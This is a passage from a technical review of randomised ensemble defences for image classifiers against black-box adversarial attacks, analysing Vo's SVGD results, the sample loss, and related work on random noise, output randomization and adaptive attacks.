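Suppose there are two classes and ten members, one with a raw-score margin of 60 and nine with margins of −1. The average margin is $(60 - 9)/10 = 5.1$, which gives the right class a probability of 99.4% and a loss of 0.006. Nine members are wrong, but training on this loss barely changes them. The gradient with respect to each member's margin is about 0.0006 in size, compared with 0.73 if a wrong member were trained on its own loss.

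Depending on one strong member doesn't matter if all ten members always answer together. It is a serious problem with random selection, because any draw that misses the strong member gives the wrong answer.

Vo's remedy is the sample loss. For each batch of training images, the program picks one member $i$ at random and adds its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x),\, y\right) + \ell\left(f_i(x),\, y\right)$$

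With ten members, each must classify the images correctly by itself on about a tenth of the batches. Averaged over the random choice, the extra term equals the mean of the members' individual losses.

To test the sample loss, Vo trained sets of ten with SVGD for up to 1,000 epochs, with and without it. These are the clean accuracies:

| | MNIST, without | MNIST, with | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with |
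|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten averaged | 99.6% | 99.7% | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| Eight random draws | 87.3% | 99.6% | 59.7% | 92.8% |
| Five random draws | 79.4% | 99.6% | 39.8% | 92.4% |
| Three random draws | 69.9% | 99.6% | 31.0% | 91.4% |
| Best member | 99.3% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| Worst member | 22.8% | 99.2% | 9.3% | 86.9% |

Without the sample loss, the CIFAR-10 set behaved almost exactly like the example. One member reached 80.8%, and the other nine averaged 12%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Five draws include the strong member 41% of the time. If accuracy is 80.8% when the draws include it and 12% otherwise, the expected accuracy is about 40%, and Vo measured 39.8%. Averaging all ten members was still 9 points more accurate than using the strong member alone, so the others had apparently learned to correct some of its mistakes.

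In the discussion, Vo understates this result by comparing 92.4% on CIFAR-10, for five draws with the sample loss, to 79% on MNIST without it. On CIFAR-10, the figure without the sample loss is 39.8%.

The sample loss clearly works, but it fixes a problem that ordinary SVGD doesn't have. The SVGD update above uses each member's own loss, as do deep ensembles. IG-BNN did too, averaging the members' losses instead of their scores. Cross-entropy is convex in the raw scores, so the loss of the averaged scores can't exceed the average of the members' losses. Training each member on its own loss therefore also keeps the loss of the averaged scores low. The ablation doesn't include a set trained this way, so it doesn't show whether the loss on the averaged scores adds anything useful.

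### Two other diversity objectives

Vo compared SVGD with three other ways of making ensemble members differ. The simplest was a deep ensemble. The other two used explicit diversity penalties, which he adapted from work on a different problem, handling test data unlike the training data.

Teney and colleagues (2022) penalise members whose predictions depend on their features in the same way. Vo's adaptation, DivReg, minimises

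$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\left(f_k(x), y\right) + \lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}\sum_{i \neq j}\nabla_{h} f_i(h_i)\cdot\nabla_{h} f_j(h_j)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of internal features that member $i$ computes from the image, and the gradient measures how much each feature affects the member's top score. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the directions of the gradients, as GAL does with the cosine, or by shrinking them. For example, if two members have gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), their dot product is 24. Halving both gradients lowers it to 6 without changing their directions.

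The adaptation has another weakness if each member has its own features. Suppose two members both have the gradient (2, 0), so the dot product of their gradients is 4. Swapping the second member's two features, along with their connections, changes its gradient to (0, 2). The dot product drops to 0, even though the member still computes the same function. The same symmetry causes problems for kernels on weights.

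Lee, Yao and Finn (2023) penalise members whose predicted labels are statistically dependent. Vo's adaptation, DivDis, minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\left(f_k(x), y\right) + \lambda_{\mathrm{MI}}\sum_{k \neq i}\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\hat{y}_k, \hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_k)\,p(\hat{y}_i)\right)$$

The KL term is the mutual information between the labels predicted by two members. It compares how often each pair of labels occurs with how often it would occur if the two members' predictions were independent. With two classes, cat and dog, the mutual information is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if the members always agree and predict each class half the time, and zero if their predictions are independent.

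On labelled training images, this penalty conflicts with accuracy. Two perfect classifiers always agree, so with ten equally common classes their mutual information is $\log 10$, or 2.30, the highest value possible. DivDis as Vo writes it therefore penalises two members for both being right. Both adapted objectives may be weaker competitors than the originals were on the problem they were designed for.

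### The tests

Vo trained sets of 10, 20 and 40 networks on MNIST. Limited computing resources restricted him to sets of 10 VGG-16s on CIFAR-10 and sets of 10 ResNet-18s on STL-10. For each method, he kept the set with the best test accuracy.

The attack was Square Attack with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The perturbation limits ranged from 0.8 to 4.0 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and from 1.2 to 6.0 on STL-10. These must be $\ell_2$ limits, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. The largest CIFAR-10 limit is more than twice the $\ell_2$ distance produced by changing every value in an image by 8/255, which is 1.74.

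A randomised defence can classify the same image correctly on one query and wrongly on the next, so Vo needed a new definition of robustness. He sent each finished adversarial image to the defended model repeatedly, recorded the share of correct answers, and averaged that share over all the images to get the robustness score. He tested only images that the defended model had classified correctly 1,000 times, so every defence scores 100% before the attack. Each evaluation set contains 500 of these images.

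Besides the four kinds of model set, the comparison included these defences and baselines:

- A single undefended network.
- An ordinary ensemble, with all its members answering every query together.
- Random noise defence.
- Region-based classification, which adds noise to the image several times and averages the scores.
- Dropout left on at test time, so that random units are missing from each answer.

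In Vo's charts, the SVGD set with random selection was more robust than all five others on all three datasets. The ordinary ensemble was only slightly more robust than the single network, so having several different networks added little robustness when they all answered together.

Clean accuracy is less flattering:

| Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.1% | 90.4% |
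| Ordinary ensemble | 94.8% | 92.2% |
| Dropout | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Random noise defence | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Region-based classification | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| SVGD set, five random draws | 92.3% | 88.2% |

The SVGD set was more accurate than random noise defence, by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on STL-10. But it was less accurate than an ordinary ensemble, by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on STL-10. On STL-10, it was also less accurate than a single network. On MNIST, the differences were too small to matter much.

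### SVGD against the other sets

The comparison between the four model sets is better evidence about SVGD, because all of them used random selection. The table below shows results for five draws from ten members at the largest perturbation limit. Vo's scores exclude images that a model misclassifies before the attack, which favours less accurate models. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy roughly corrects for this by counting those images as failures.

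| | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 score, 4.0 | Corrected | STL-10 clean | STL-10 score, 6.0 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.0% | 52.3% | 49.2% | 91.6% | 82.9% | 75.9% |
| DivReg | 94.3% | 53.6% | 50.5% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 81.9% |
| DivDis | 93.3% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| SVGD | 92.3% | 65.8% | 60.7% | 88.2% | 92.8% | 81.8% |

On CIFAR-10, SVGD beats DivDis by 10 points, about three times the sampling error expected with 500 images, and the correction reduces the lead only to about 9. On STL-10, SVGD leads DivReg by 1.5 points, which is within the sampling error, and the correction removes that lead. All three diversity objectives beat independent training on STL-10 by about the same amount.

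The correction is too generous to all four sets, because a set may get an image right on average and still get it wrong in one of 1,000 tries. It is probably most generous to the SVGD set, whose members were the least accurate individually.

Most of Vo's results, but not all, support his conclusion that his method is more robust than the other sets across settings. With one CIFAR-10 member drawn per query, DivDis did better than SVGD at the three smallest limits, scoring 95.1% to SVGD's 90.2% at a limit of 0.8. On MNIST, with ten draws from 20 members, DivReg scored 62.6% at the largest limit and SVGD 60.0%. Vo also concludes that his method significantly outperforms the other diversity schemes on both robustness and clean accuracy. This is wrong for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where SVGD had the lowest clean accuracy of the four.

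The appendix also has some errors that make small differences hard to trust. For ten SVGD members on MNIST, for example, the results for five and eight draws are identical at every perturbation limit, which looks like a copying mistake.

### How many members to draw

Drawing a larger subset increases the number of combinations an attacker faces. Drawing five times from ten members, with replacement, gives 2,002 combinations, compared with ten for a single draw. These combinations aren't equally likely. Each combination of five different members comes up on average 120 times in 100,000 queries, while five copies of a given member come up once.

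But averaging also makes the answers more alike. If the members' margins on an image have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ independent draws has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

If the members' answers have a standard deviation of 2, so do the answers from single random draws, but averages of five draws have a standard deviation of only 0.89. Going from one draw to five multiplies the number of combinations by 200 but cuts the variance of the answers by 80%. If the spread is what disrupts the attacker, the extra combinations shouldn't make up for the lost variance.

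Vo's MNIST results with 40 members support this. The scores are for the largest perturbation limit:

| Members drawn | Possible combinations | SVGD | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 88.2% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 11,480 | 77.8% | 74.6% |
| 5 | 1.1 million | 76.5% | 70.8% |
| 20 | 2.8 quadrillion | 56.8% | 49.0% |
| 30 | about 3 × 10¹⁹ | 52.2% | 40.0% |

The number of combinations grew enormously, but robustness fell by 36 points for the SVGD set and 40 for the independent set. Vo introduced subsets partly to increase the effective number of models an attacker faces, but that number evidently does not account for the set's robustness.

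There is still a good reason to draw more than one. A single member is less accurate than an average, and it may be much easier to fool than the others. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the SVGD set:

| Members drawn | Clean accuracy | Score, 0.8 | Score, 2.4 | Score, 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 90.2% | 82.2% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 91.1% | 99.8% | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| 5 | 92.3% | 99.6% | 87.1% | 65.8% |
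| 8 | 92.5% | 99.7% | 86.2% | 66.0% |

Three draws gave the best robustness at every limit Vo tested, though clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with five. There is little reason to use one draw here, since its clean accuracy was almost the same as that of random noise defence.

The size of the whole set also matters. On MNIST, with one member drawn, the SVGD score at the largest limit rose from 80.0% with ten members to 83.5% with 20 and 88.2% with 40. But 40 independently trained members scored 80.2%, slightly better than ten trained with SVGD. With three draws, the 40 independent members scored 74.6%, compared with 70.3% for the ten SVGD members. Training more networks could therefore give a similar benefit without SVGD, at least on MNIST.

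Larger SVGD sets need a lot of compute and memory when the networks are big. Bella's low-rank corrections would greatly reduce both, though Doan and colleagues acknowledge that Bella may not capture the full diversity of the posterior. Its members also use the same frozen network, so they could share many of its weaknesses. Nobody seems to have tested Bella with random selection.

### What a high score can hide

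Square Attack normally stops at the first wrong answer. This works against a fixed network, which always gives the same answer to the same image. When a random member answers each query, the attack may stop too early, after fooling only one weak member. Vo then submits that image many times, the other members answer correctly, and the defence gets a high score.

On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.8, with one of ten members drawn per query, the independent set scored 90.0%, SVGD scored 90.2% and DivReg scored 90.6%. These scores are suspiciously close to the 90% we would see if every attack stopped after fooling exactly one member, since the other nine would still be right. This could be a coincidence. A set would also score 90% if the attack fooled all ten members on a tenth of the images and failed on the rest, so the average score isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

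In the first case, every image has a one-in-ten chance of getting a wrong answer, so an attacker who sends an image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one error. In the second, resending doesn't help, and 90% of the images are safe. Publishing the results for each image, instead of one average, would show which case this is. Continuing the attack until an image fools the set in most of several repeated queries would also show this.

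Choosing only images that are classified correctly 1,000 times before the attack could also help the less accurate sets. With one draw per query, 1,000 tries will almost certainly use all ten members, so an image is chosen only if all ten get it right. Less accurate members will all be right on fewer images, and those will tend to be the easier ones. If Vo chose the 500 images separately for each defence, the SVGD set on CIFAR-10 probably had an easier test than the independent set. Using the same images for every defence would avoid this.

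### Where the extra diversity comes from

Vo measured diversity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each member's probabilities $p_k$ and the average of all the members' probabilities, $\bar{p}$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_k, \bar{p}) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_k \,\|\, q\right) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\left(\bar{p} \,\|\, q\right), \qquad q = \frac{p_k + \bar{p}}{2}$$

The divergence is zero if the member agrees exactly with the average. With two classes, a member that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 when the average gives it 0.7 has a divergence of about 0.03. On the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 test sets, the SVGD members had the highest divergence and the independently trained members had the lowest.

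That is good evidence of predictive diversity on ordinary images, but some of the diversity may come from errors. One SVGD member drawn at random was right on 87.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 92.2% for an independent member. Members that make more mistakes will usually disagree more, even if nothing pushes them apart. Comparing only the images that all the members classify correctly would measure diversity better.

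The repulsion may not be the source of the diversity either. Besides repelling one another, the SVGD set's members trained jointly on an averaged loss, received the sample loss, and shared gradients through the kernel, none of which applied to the independent set. The sample-loss ablation shows that the averaged loss can make members extremely different by letting nine of them rely on the tenth. The sample loss corrects most of this, but members are still about 4 points less accurate than independent ones, so some of the effect may remain.

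Repulsion between weights also tends to be very weak in networks this large, unless $\gamma$ is high enough to compensate. The chapter's ablations change only the sample loss, so they can't show whether repulsion made the set more diverse or more robust. Training the same set with $\gamma = 0$ would test this directly.

The evidence for randomness is better. Vo's networks were only slightly more robust than a single network when Vo combined their outputs, but much more robust when Vo drew from them at random. SVGD can't explain this difference because the networks were trained independently.

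*Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformer Models* (2023), from a separate line of work, found something similar. It used four image classifiers, each trained on images scrambled with a different secret key. A random selection of their outputs resisted Square Attack better than a fixed average of all four. A white-box attacker who knew all the keys succeeded almost equally often against both. The members were equally diverse either way, so only the random selection can explain the advantage under Square Attack.

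The follow-up, *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), averages at least three randomly chosen outputs. Its procedure runs every member before choosing the outputs, so it saves no computation compared with a full ensemble. Vo's defence can choose the members first and run only those.

### The attacks Vo left out

The chapter's robustness results all come from Square Attack. Vo concentrated on score-based attacks because they need fewer queries, which is reasonable for a first test. But he didn't test the defence against decision-based, transfer or adaptive attacks, and each of these could give a different result.

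A decision-based attacker would usually not see small differences between the members' scores, because the label would change only near the boundary between classes. Vo and two colleagues had already published two decision-based attacks in 2022, so he was well placed to test this. According to his publication list, one of them, RamBoAttack, is designed to avoid being misled by noisy gradient estimates. Random selection works partly by making those estimates noisy, so RamBoAttack would have been an obvious test.

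A transfer attack would test diversity more directly. The attacker makes the image using a substitute model and can submit it only once, so varying the answers between queries gives no protection. The set resists the attack only if the members it draws don't share the substitute's weaknesses.

An adaptive attacker would know that the answers are random and could query each image several times before deciding whether to keep a change. This is the most worrying gap, because a standard attack on a random defence may not account for the randomness. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even the leading defence of a related kind, which alters the scores a model returns without retraining it.

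The comparison also lacks an adversarially trained network. Vo excluded adversarial training because it lowers clean accuracy, but his own method also lowers it on STL-10. An earlier chapter of his thesis suggests such a network would be a strong competitor. In an ImageNet test that changed 0.2% of the pixels, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 1% accuracy and random noise defence kept 42.6%. A network adversarially trained under an $\ell_2$ limit kept 66.4%, while one trained under an $\ell_\infty$ limit kept only 11.8%.

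## How random model selection fares against adaptive attackers

Vo tested random selection with an attack that takes each answer at face value. An adaptive attacker can instead send the same image many times and average what comes back. If $f_k(x)$ is the score that member $k$ gives to image $x$, and each of the $K$ members is equally likely to answer, the average approaches

$$\bar{f}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

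When an attacker repeats the same query and averages the results, the average approaches the output of an ordinary ensemble that averages its members. With enough repeats, the attacker is effectively attacking a fixed function, and all the score-based attacks work as usual. Drawing small groups of members instead of single ones changes the formula slightly, but the average still converges to a fixed function.

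### The price of averaging

Suppose the members' scores on an image have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To find out whether a change to the image helped, the attacker compares the old image with the new one, using $N$ answers for each. The standard error of the measured difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$, so reaching a standard error of $s$ takes

$$N = \frac{2\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

pairs of queries. Here are three illustrative cases:

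| True change in score | Spread between members | Tolerated error | Query pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 1,250 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50 |

The first case takes 10,000 queries for a single comparison, which is as many as Vo allowed for a whole image. The number of queries grows with the square of the spread, so halving the spread cuts it to a quarter. Diversity therefore makes the attack take more queries, but the formula doesn't show whether any nearby image fools the members. If one does, diversity of this kind only makes it harder to find.

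The third case shows that the attacker can save the most queries by making bigger changes to the image. If a probe moves the score ten times as far, the attacker can tolerate ten times the error and needs only a hundredth as many queries. But a large step gives a less accurate estimate of the slope at the current image and may overshoot, which limits how far the attacker can take this.

Random selection from a small set is also easier to average out than ordinary noise. If the members are fixed networks and one answers each query, an image can get at most $K$ different answers. With ten members, an attacker who records the distinct answers will see all ten after about 29 queries on average. Averaging them gives the exact mean, so the first comparison in the table would take about 59 queries instead of 10,000. The attacker also gets the members' individual scores, which are more useful than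 the mean.

The defender could hide which members produced each answer by rounding the scores, adding a little noise, or averaging a random group for each answer. Groups of five have far too many combinations for an attacker to list, but their answers also vary less, so an attacker using plain averaging needs only 1,000 pairs instead of 5,000.

Another possible fix is to choose the ensemble member based on the image, so that repeating a query always gives the same result. But the attacker can then get a new draw by changing one pixel by one brightness step.

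Fooling the average is not enough to beat random selection, however. If three members have margins of −0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the average margin is negative, but a randomly chosen member is still correct two times out of three. The attacker has to fool most of the members.

### Random noise defence

The best-studied way of making answers vary uses one network and adds Gaussian noise to each input. Qin, Fan and colleagues analyse it in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Write $\nu$ for the size of the defender's noise and $\mu$ for the size of the attacker's probe. Their main result is that the ratio $\alpha = \nu/\mu$ controls how fast an attack based on estimated gradients is guaranteed to converge. The bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to

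$$\left(\alpha + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)^2$$

With $\nu = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.001$, the ratio $\nu/\mu$ is 20, and the bound is about 860 times what it would be without noise. If the attacker raises $\mu$ to 0.01, the factor falls to about 15.

This fits the simple calculation above, but it's weaker support for the defence than it looks. The theorem gives an upper limit on how many queries the attacker needs. Raising that limit weakens the attacker's guarantee, but a real attack could still succeed much sooner. The result for random search is also an upper limit, in this case on the probability that noise reverses a comparison, so it limits how much the defence can help without proving that it helps.

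Qin and colleagues also analyse averaging. Their bound improves as the number of repeats $M$ grows, but a term proportional to $\nu^4/\mu^2$ remains even when $M$ is infinite, and they conclude that averaging has a limited effect. That term seems to be an artefact of the proof. With infinitely many repeats, the attacker knows the noise-averaged score exactly, and this function is at least as smooth as the original. The standard guarantee for an attack on a fixed function then applies, with no extra term for the noise.

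Their experiments are more informative. They gave each attack 10,000 queries per image, used $\nu = 0.02$, and let the attacker average 1, 5 or 10 answers. These are the percentages of attacks that failed, so lower is better for the attacker. NES is the random-direction estimator that Ilyas and colleagues used, and Bandit also reuses information from earlier estimates. SignHunter and ECO are search methods.

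| | CIFAR-10, 1 answer | 5 | 10 | ImageNet, 1 answer | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 22.4% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| NES | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 67.8% | 69.2% |

Averaging made ECO worse, and made NES slightly worse on ImageNet, because the attack could have used each repeated query for another step. With ten times the query budget, averaging ten answers reduced NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 76.2% to 69.1%.

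But Square Attack, already the strongest attack in the table, gained the most. Averaging ten answers cut its failures on CIFAR-10 by 60% within the same budget, and its successful attacks there used fewer queries on average, 223 instead of 380. "Limited effect" describes this result poorly, and the result matters because a defender has to worry about the strongest attack.

Larger probes also helped the attacker, up to a point. When the attacker's probe matched the defender's noise, at 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, raising the probe from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

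Qin and colleagues then let the attacker tune both the probe size and the number of repeats. The table gives the results for a large CIFAR-10 network under Square Attack, with a perturbation limit of 0.05. The fine-tuned version was trained briefly on noisy images so that it can tolerate noise of 0.05 instead of 0.02.

| | Clean accuracy | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.6% | 2.0% |
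| Random noise | 93.6% | 11.6% |
| Random noise, fine-tuned network | 92.4% | 37.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 49.9% |
| Adversarial training and random noise | 87.4% | 73.0% |

Random noise alone stopped only about one attack in nine. Adversarial training stopped far more, but lowered clean accuracy by four points more than noise did. Adding noise to the adversarially trained network stopped another 23% of attacks, so randomness may be most useful when added to an already robust network. A later paper, *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, also describes random noise defence as having limited robustness.

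### Noise added to the answer

The defender can also leave the image unchanged and add noise to the model's output. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to the class probabilities before returning them. On ImageNet, noise with a variance of 0.0001 reduced the success rate of Ilyas and colleagues' query-limited attack from 100% to 73%, and a variance of 0.01 reduced it to 2%.

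They also tested attackers who averaged 10, 50 or 100 answers and had twice the usual query limit. Averaging did not help ZOO, the finite-difference attack, when it used its usual Adam optimiser. This result offers little reassurance because the probe size was only 0.0001. With a noise variance of 0.01, averaging 100 answers still leaves an error of about 70 in each estimated slope. For comparison, a slope of 1 would mean that moving one pixel value across its whole range changes the probability from 0 to 1. Reducing the error to 1 would take about 500,000 query pairs per pixel value, far more than the 100 repeats tested.

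Park and colleagues tried larger probes, which slightly increased ZOO's success against the defence but made ZOO much worse against an undefended network. So ZOO is poorly suited to noisy outputs, and we can't infer much from its failure about attacks that tolerate larger steps.

The result changed when ZOO used Newton's method as its optimiser. An attacker who averaged answers could then succeed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The noise in that test had a standard deviation of 1, the lowest level at which the attack failed without averaging. If the defender adds that much noise to the probabilities, an honest user gets the wrong label about two-thirds of the time, even when the network is certain of the right one. Park and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test attackers with more queries.

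An earlier version of the work, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, gives a reason why averaging might fail however many answers the attacker collects. ZOO's loss uses the logarithm of each probability, and the average of a logarithm isn't the logarithm of the average. If the true probability is $p$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then approximately

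$$\mathbb{E}[\log(p + \text{noise})] \approx \log p - \frac{\sigma^2}{2p^2}$$

For $p = 0.1$ and a noise level of 0.02, the result is too low by 0.02, and more repeats won't correct it. The attacker can avoid this bias by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The noise then averages to zero, so the bias disappears as the number of repeats grows. The same applies to random model selection.

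### When the attacker knows every member

A white-box attacker doesn't need finite differences, so it never divides the noise by a small probe size. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) treats the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, the defender picks a CIFAR-10 network at random, and the attacker gets that network's gradient and takes one PGD step. The game ends when a network misclassifies the image or after 20 rounds. The perturbation limit is 8/255.

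One ordinary network lasted about 2.3 rounds, and switching between three ordinary networks with different architectures doubled this to 4.6. But one adversarially trained network lasted about 8.4 rounds without switching, and switching between three of them only extended this to 9.7. Adding an ordinary network to an adversarially trained set weakened it, since the ordinary network was usually the first to fail. These averages cover only the attacks that succeeded, so they don't measure how often the defence held for all 20 rounds.

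Ahmed and colleagues blame the failure on shared loss gradients, which let an attack step against one member also help against the next. They report cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.97 for a ResNet-18 and a VGG11, regardless of the training method.

That would be remarkably high for two different architectures, but the evidence is weak because each experiment used a single image. It is also unclear whether the measured quantity is the similarity of the loss gradients, as the text states, or of the total perturbations, as the caption of the results table states. Total perturbations could be similar because they include the same earlier steps. The explanation is still plausible, and Ahmed and colleagues planned to test it by training members to have different gradients. They also left black-box attacks for later.

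The tests can also overstate robustness. The usual adaptive white-box attack follows the average gradient of all the members. These gradients can cancel, as in the ensembles that MORA attacked, and the attack then finds no adversarial example, even though fooling just one of two members would make half of the answers wrong.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this kind of adaptive PGD overstates the robustness of random selection. The paper's attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, adjusting the perturbation and keeping each change only if it does not raise the ensemble's accuracy. Under ARC, existing randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

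In a 2023 follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, they worked out when random selection can be useful. The case of two equally likely members is easy to check by hand. Divide the images into five groups:

- The attacker can fool neither member.
- The attacker can fool only A, on a share $a$ of the images.
- The attacker can fool only B, on a share $b$.
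- The attacker can fool either member but needs a different perturbation for each, on a share $c$.
- One perturbation fools both members, on a share $d$.

The attacker causes errors at a rate of $a + c + d$ against A alone and $b + c + d$ against B alone. The rate against random selection is $(a + b + c)/2 + d$. Random selection therefore beats both members only if $c$ is greater than the difference between $a$ and $b$.

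For example, let $a$ be 10%, $b$ 20%, $c$ 15% and $d$ 25%. The error rates are 50% for A, 60% for B and 47.5% for random selection. If 10 points move from $c$ to $d$ because the models share more weaknesses, the error rates for A and B stay the same, but the rate for random selection rises to 52.5%. The defender would then do better to always use A.

For diversity to help here, the members need separate weaknesses on the same images and must be about equally robust. Even then the gain is limited, since the attacker still gets a wrong answer half the time on every image in group $c$. The idea still has some promise, because Dbouk and Shanbhag's follow-up proposes a boosting method for training such sets and reports that it defends well against strong $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

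### The favourable evidence

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, came closest to giving members separate weaknesses. They trained three to eight ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a penalty whenever a gradient step against one member raised another's loss, and a second penalty for similar gradient directions. The second penalty did little by itself. With three members, those trained with it alone correctly classified only 21% of adversarial examples built against another member. The first penalty alone gave 85.9%, and both together gave 96.2%.

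Transfer between members stayed low under a range of attacks, including ones designed to transfer well, and clean accuracy remained at about 94%. When 20-step PGD examples were built against one member and tested on another, accuracy was 95.8% with three members and 89.9% with eight. Adversarially trained networks scored 59.0% in the same kind of test.

Each member had no robustness to an attack on itself, so the average over all pairs depends on how often the attacker targets the member in use. With eight members, the attacker targets a different one seven times in eight. Average robustness in those cases was 89.9%, and seven eighths of that is 78.7%, the figure that Abdelnabi and Fritz report for the whole set.

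They then gave the attacker several members at once. An attacker with access to three members of a four-member set could fool those three, but the fourth still classified 96.9% of the attacked images correctly. An attacker with access to all four reduced every member's accuracy to about 0%, using a single perturbation within the usual limit of 0.031. As with DVERGE, one small perturbation could fool members that shared hardly any weaknesses.

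Abdelnabi and Fritz propose giving each customer or device one randomly chosen member, which stays the same across queries. This seems a much better use of diversity than switching members on every query, which lets an attacker sample the whole set. An attacker with one device can average its answers over any number of queries and learn nothing about the members in other devices, but the defence fails if the attacker can buy enough devices.

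Jasser and Garibay (2021), in *Resilience from Diversity*, do switch on every query. They trained ten networks together and regularly compared pairs of them. When chosen weights in the first layer were too close, the program nudged them apart. The attacker built each adversarial example on a random member, and the score is the average accuracy of all ten members on the results. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255:

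| | Independent | Pushed apart | Independent, adversarial training | Pushed apart, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.3% | 95.2% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| One gradient step | 50.8% | 54.0% | 62.9% | 63.0% |
| PGD | 12.4% | 35.8% | 58.9% | 59.2% |
| PGD with momentum | 15.2% | 22.1% | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 12.5% | 35.2% | 59.3% | 59.5% |

Pushing the weights apart nearly tripled accuracy under PGD with almost no loss of clean accuracy, a real improvement in resistance to transfer. The advantage fell to 7 points when the attack used momentum, a standard way of making examples transfer better. With adversarial training, the advantage almost disappeared, although at double the perturbation limit the adversarially trained models whose weights were pushed apart led by 1 to 2 points.

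The averaged-gradient attack is meant to counter randomness, but here it was no better than ordinary PGD, and on MNIST it was weaker. Averaging gradients over all ten members should produce a stronger attack than using a single member. The attack tested may have averaged repeated gradients from the same member, which would add no information about the other nine. Jasser and Garibay assume that the attacker knows every member's weights, so an attack on all ten at once would have been the natural test.

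Farshadfar, Sadeghzadeh Mesgar and Jalili (2025), in *Divergent Twins Fencing*, tested two slightly different networks, trained with different loss functions, as a defence against query-based attacks. They measured the success rate and average number of queries for two strong attacks, compared the results with those of a random noise defence, and concluded that their method was effective. Two networks need far less storage than ten. But if the defence answers each query with one of the two at random, an attacker who repeats a query will see both answers after three tries on average, and can then compute their exact mean.

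### Defences that need only one network

Storing ten networks takes ten times the space of storing one, so random selection should be compared with defences that alter the scores of a single network. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds noise to the raw scores only when the network's confidence is low. This targets attackers fairly well, because an attack has to pass through low-confidence images to reach a wrong label, while most ordinary images get confident answers. On ImageNet, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 when confidence was below 0.3 reduced attack success to almost zero and lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point.

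An attacker can average this noise away too. If each class gets independent noise, measuring a change in the margin to within 0.01 takes about 400 query pairs. A whole attack therefore needs many queries, but noise alone is enough to cause this, without a second network.

Random Logit Scaling, the 2026 defence by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies a model's raw scores (logits) by a random factor. If the same positive factor multiplies the score of every class, the predicted label never changes, so clean accuracy is unaffected. Random model selection can change both the label and clean accuracy, because ensemble members disagree about some ordinary images.

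However, the attacker may be able to undo a shared factor without averaging. Suppose the raw scores for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0. The factor could change them to 4, 2 and 0, or to 1, 0.5 and 0, but cat's lead over dog is always half of its lead over fox. If a change to the image makes the raw scores 1.9, 1.1 and 0, that ratio drops from 0.50 to 0.42, whatever the factor. The attacker can calculate the ratio from the returned probabilities with one query per image, and the ratio reaches zero exactly when dog's score equals cat's. A convincing evaluation of random scaling must include this attack. Random selection doesn't have this weakness, because members differ in more than scale.

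Two other defences from 2026, Dashed Line Defense and the gradient confusion method of Javeri and colleagues, also target attackers who learn from returned scores. Fu, Luo and Guo found that adaptive attacks can bypass the leading score-altering defence, which is a reason to be careful with all defences of this kind. Any defence that changes the scores but never the label leaves every adversarial example in place, so it can't stop a transfer attack or a decision-based attack that ignores the scores.

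Random model selection varies the labels near the decision boundary, which might slow a decision-based attacker. This is the best argument for the extra networks, but none of the model-switching experiments above tested it.

### Counting success when the answers vary

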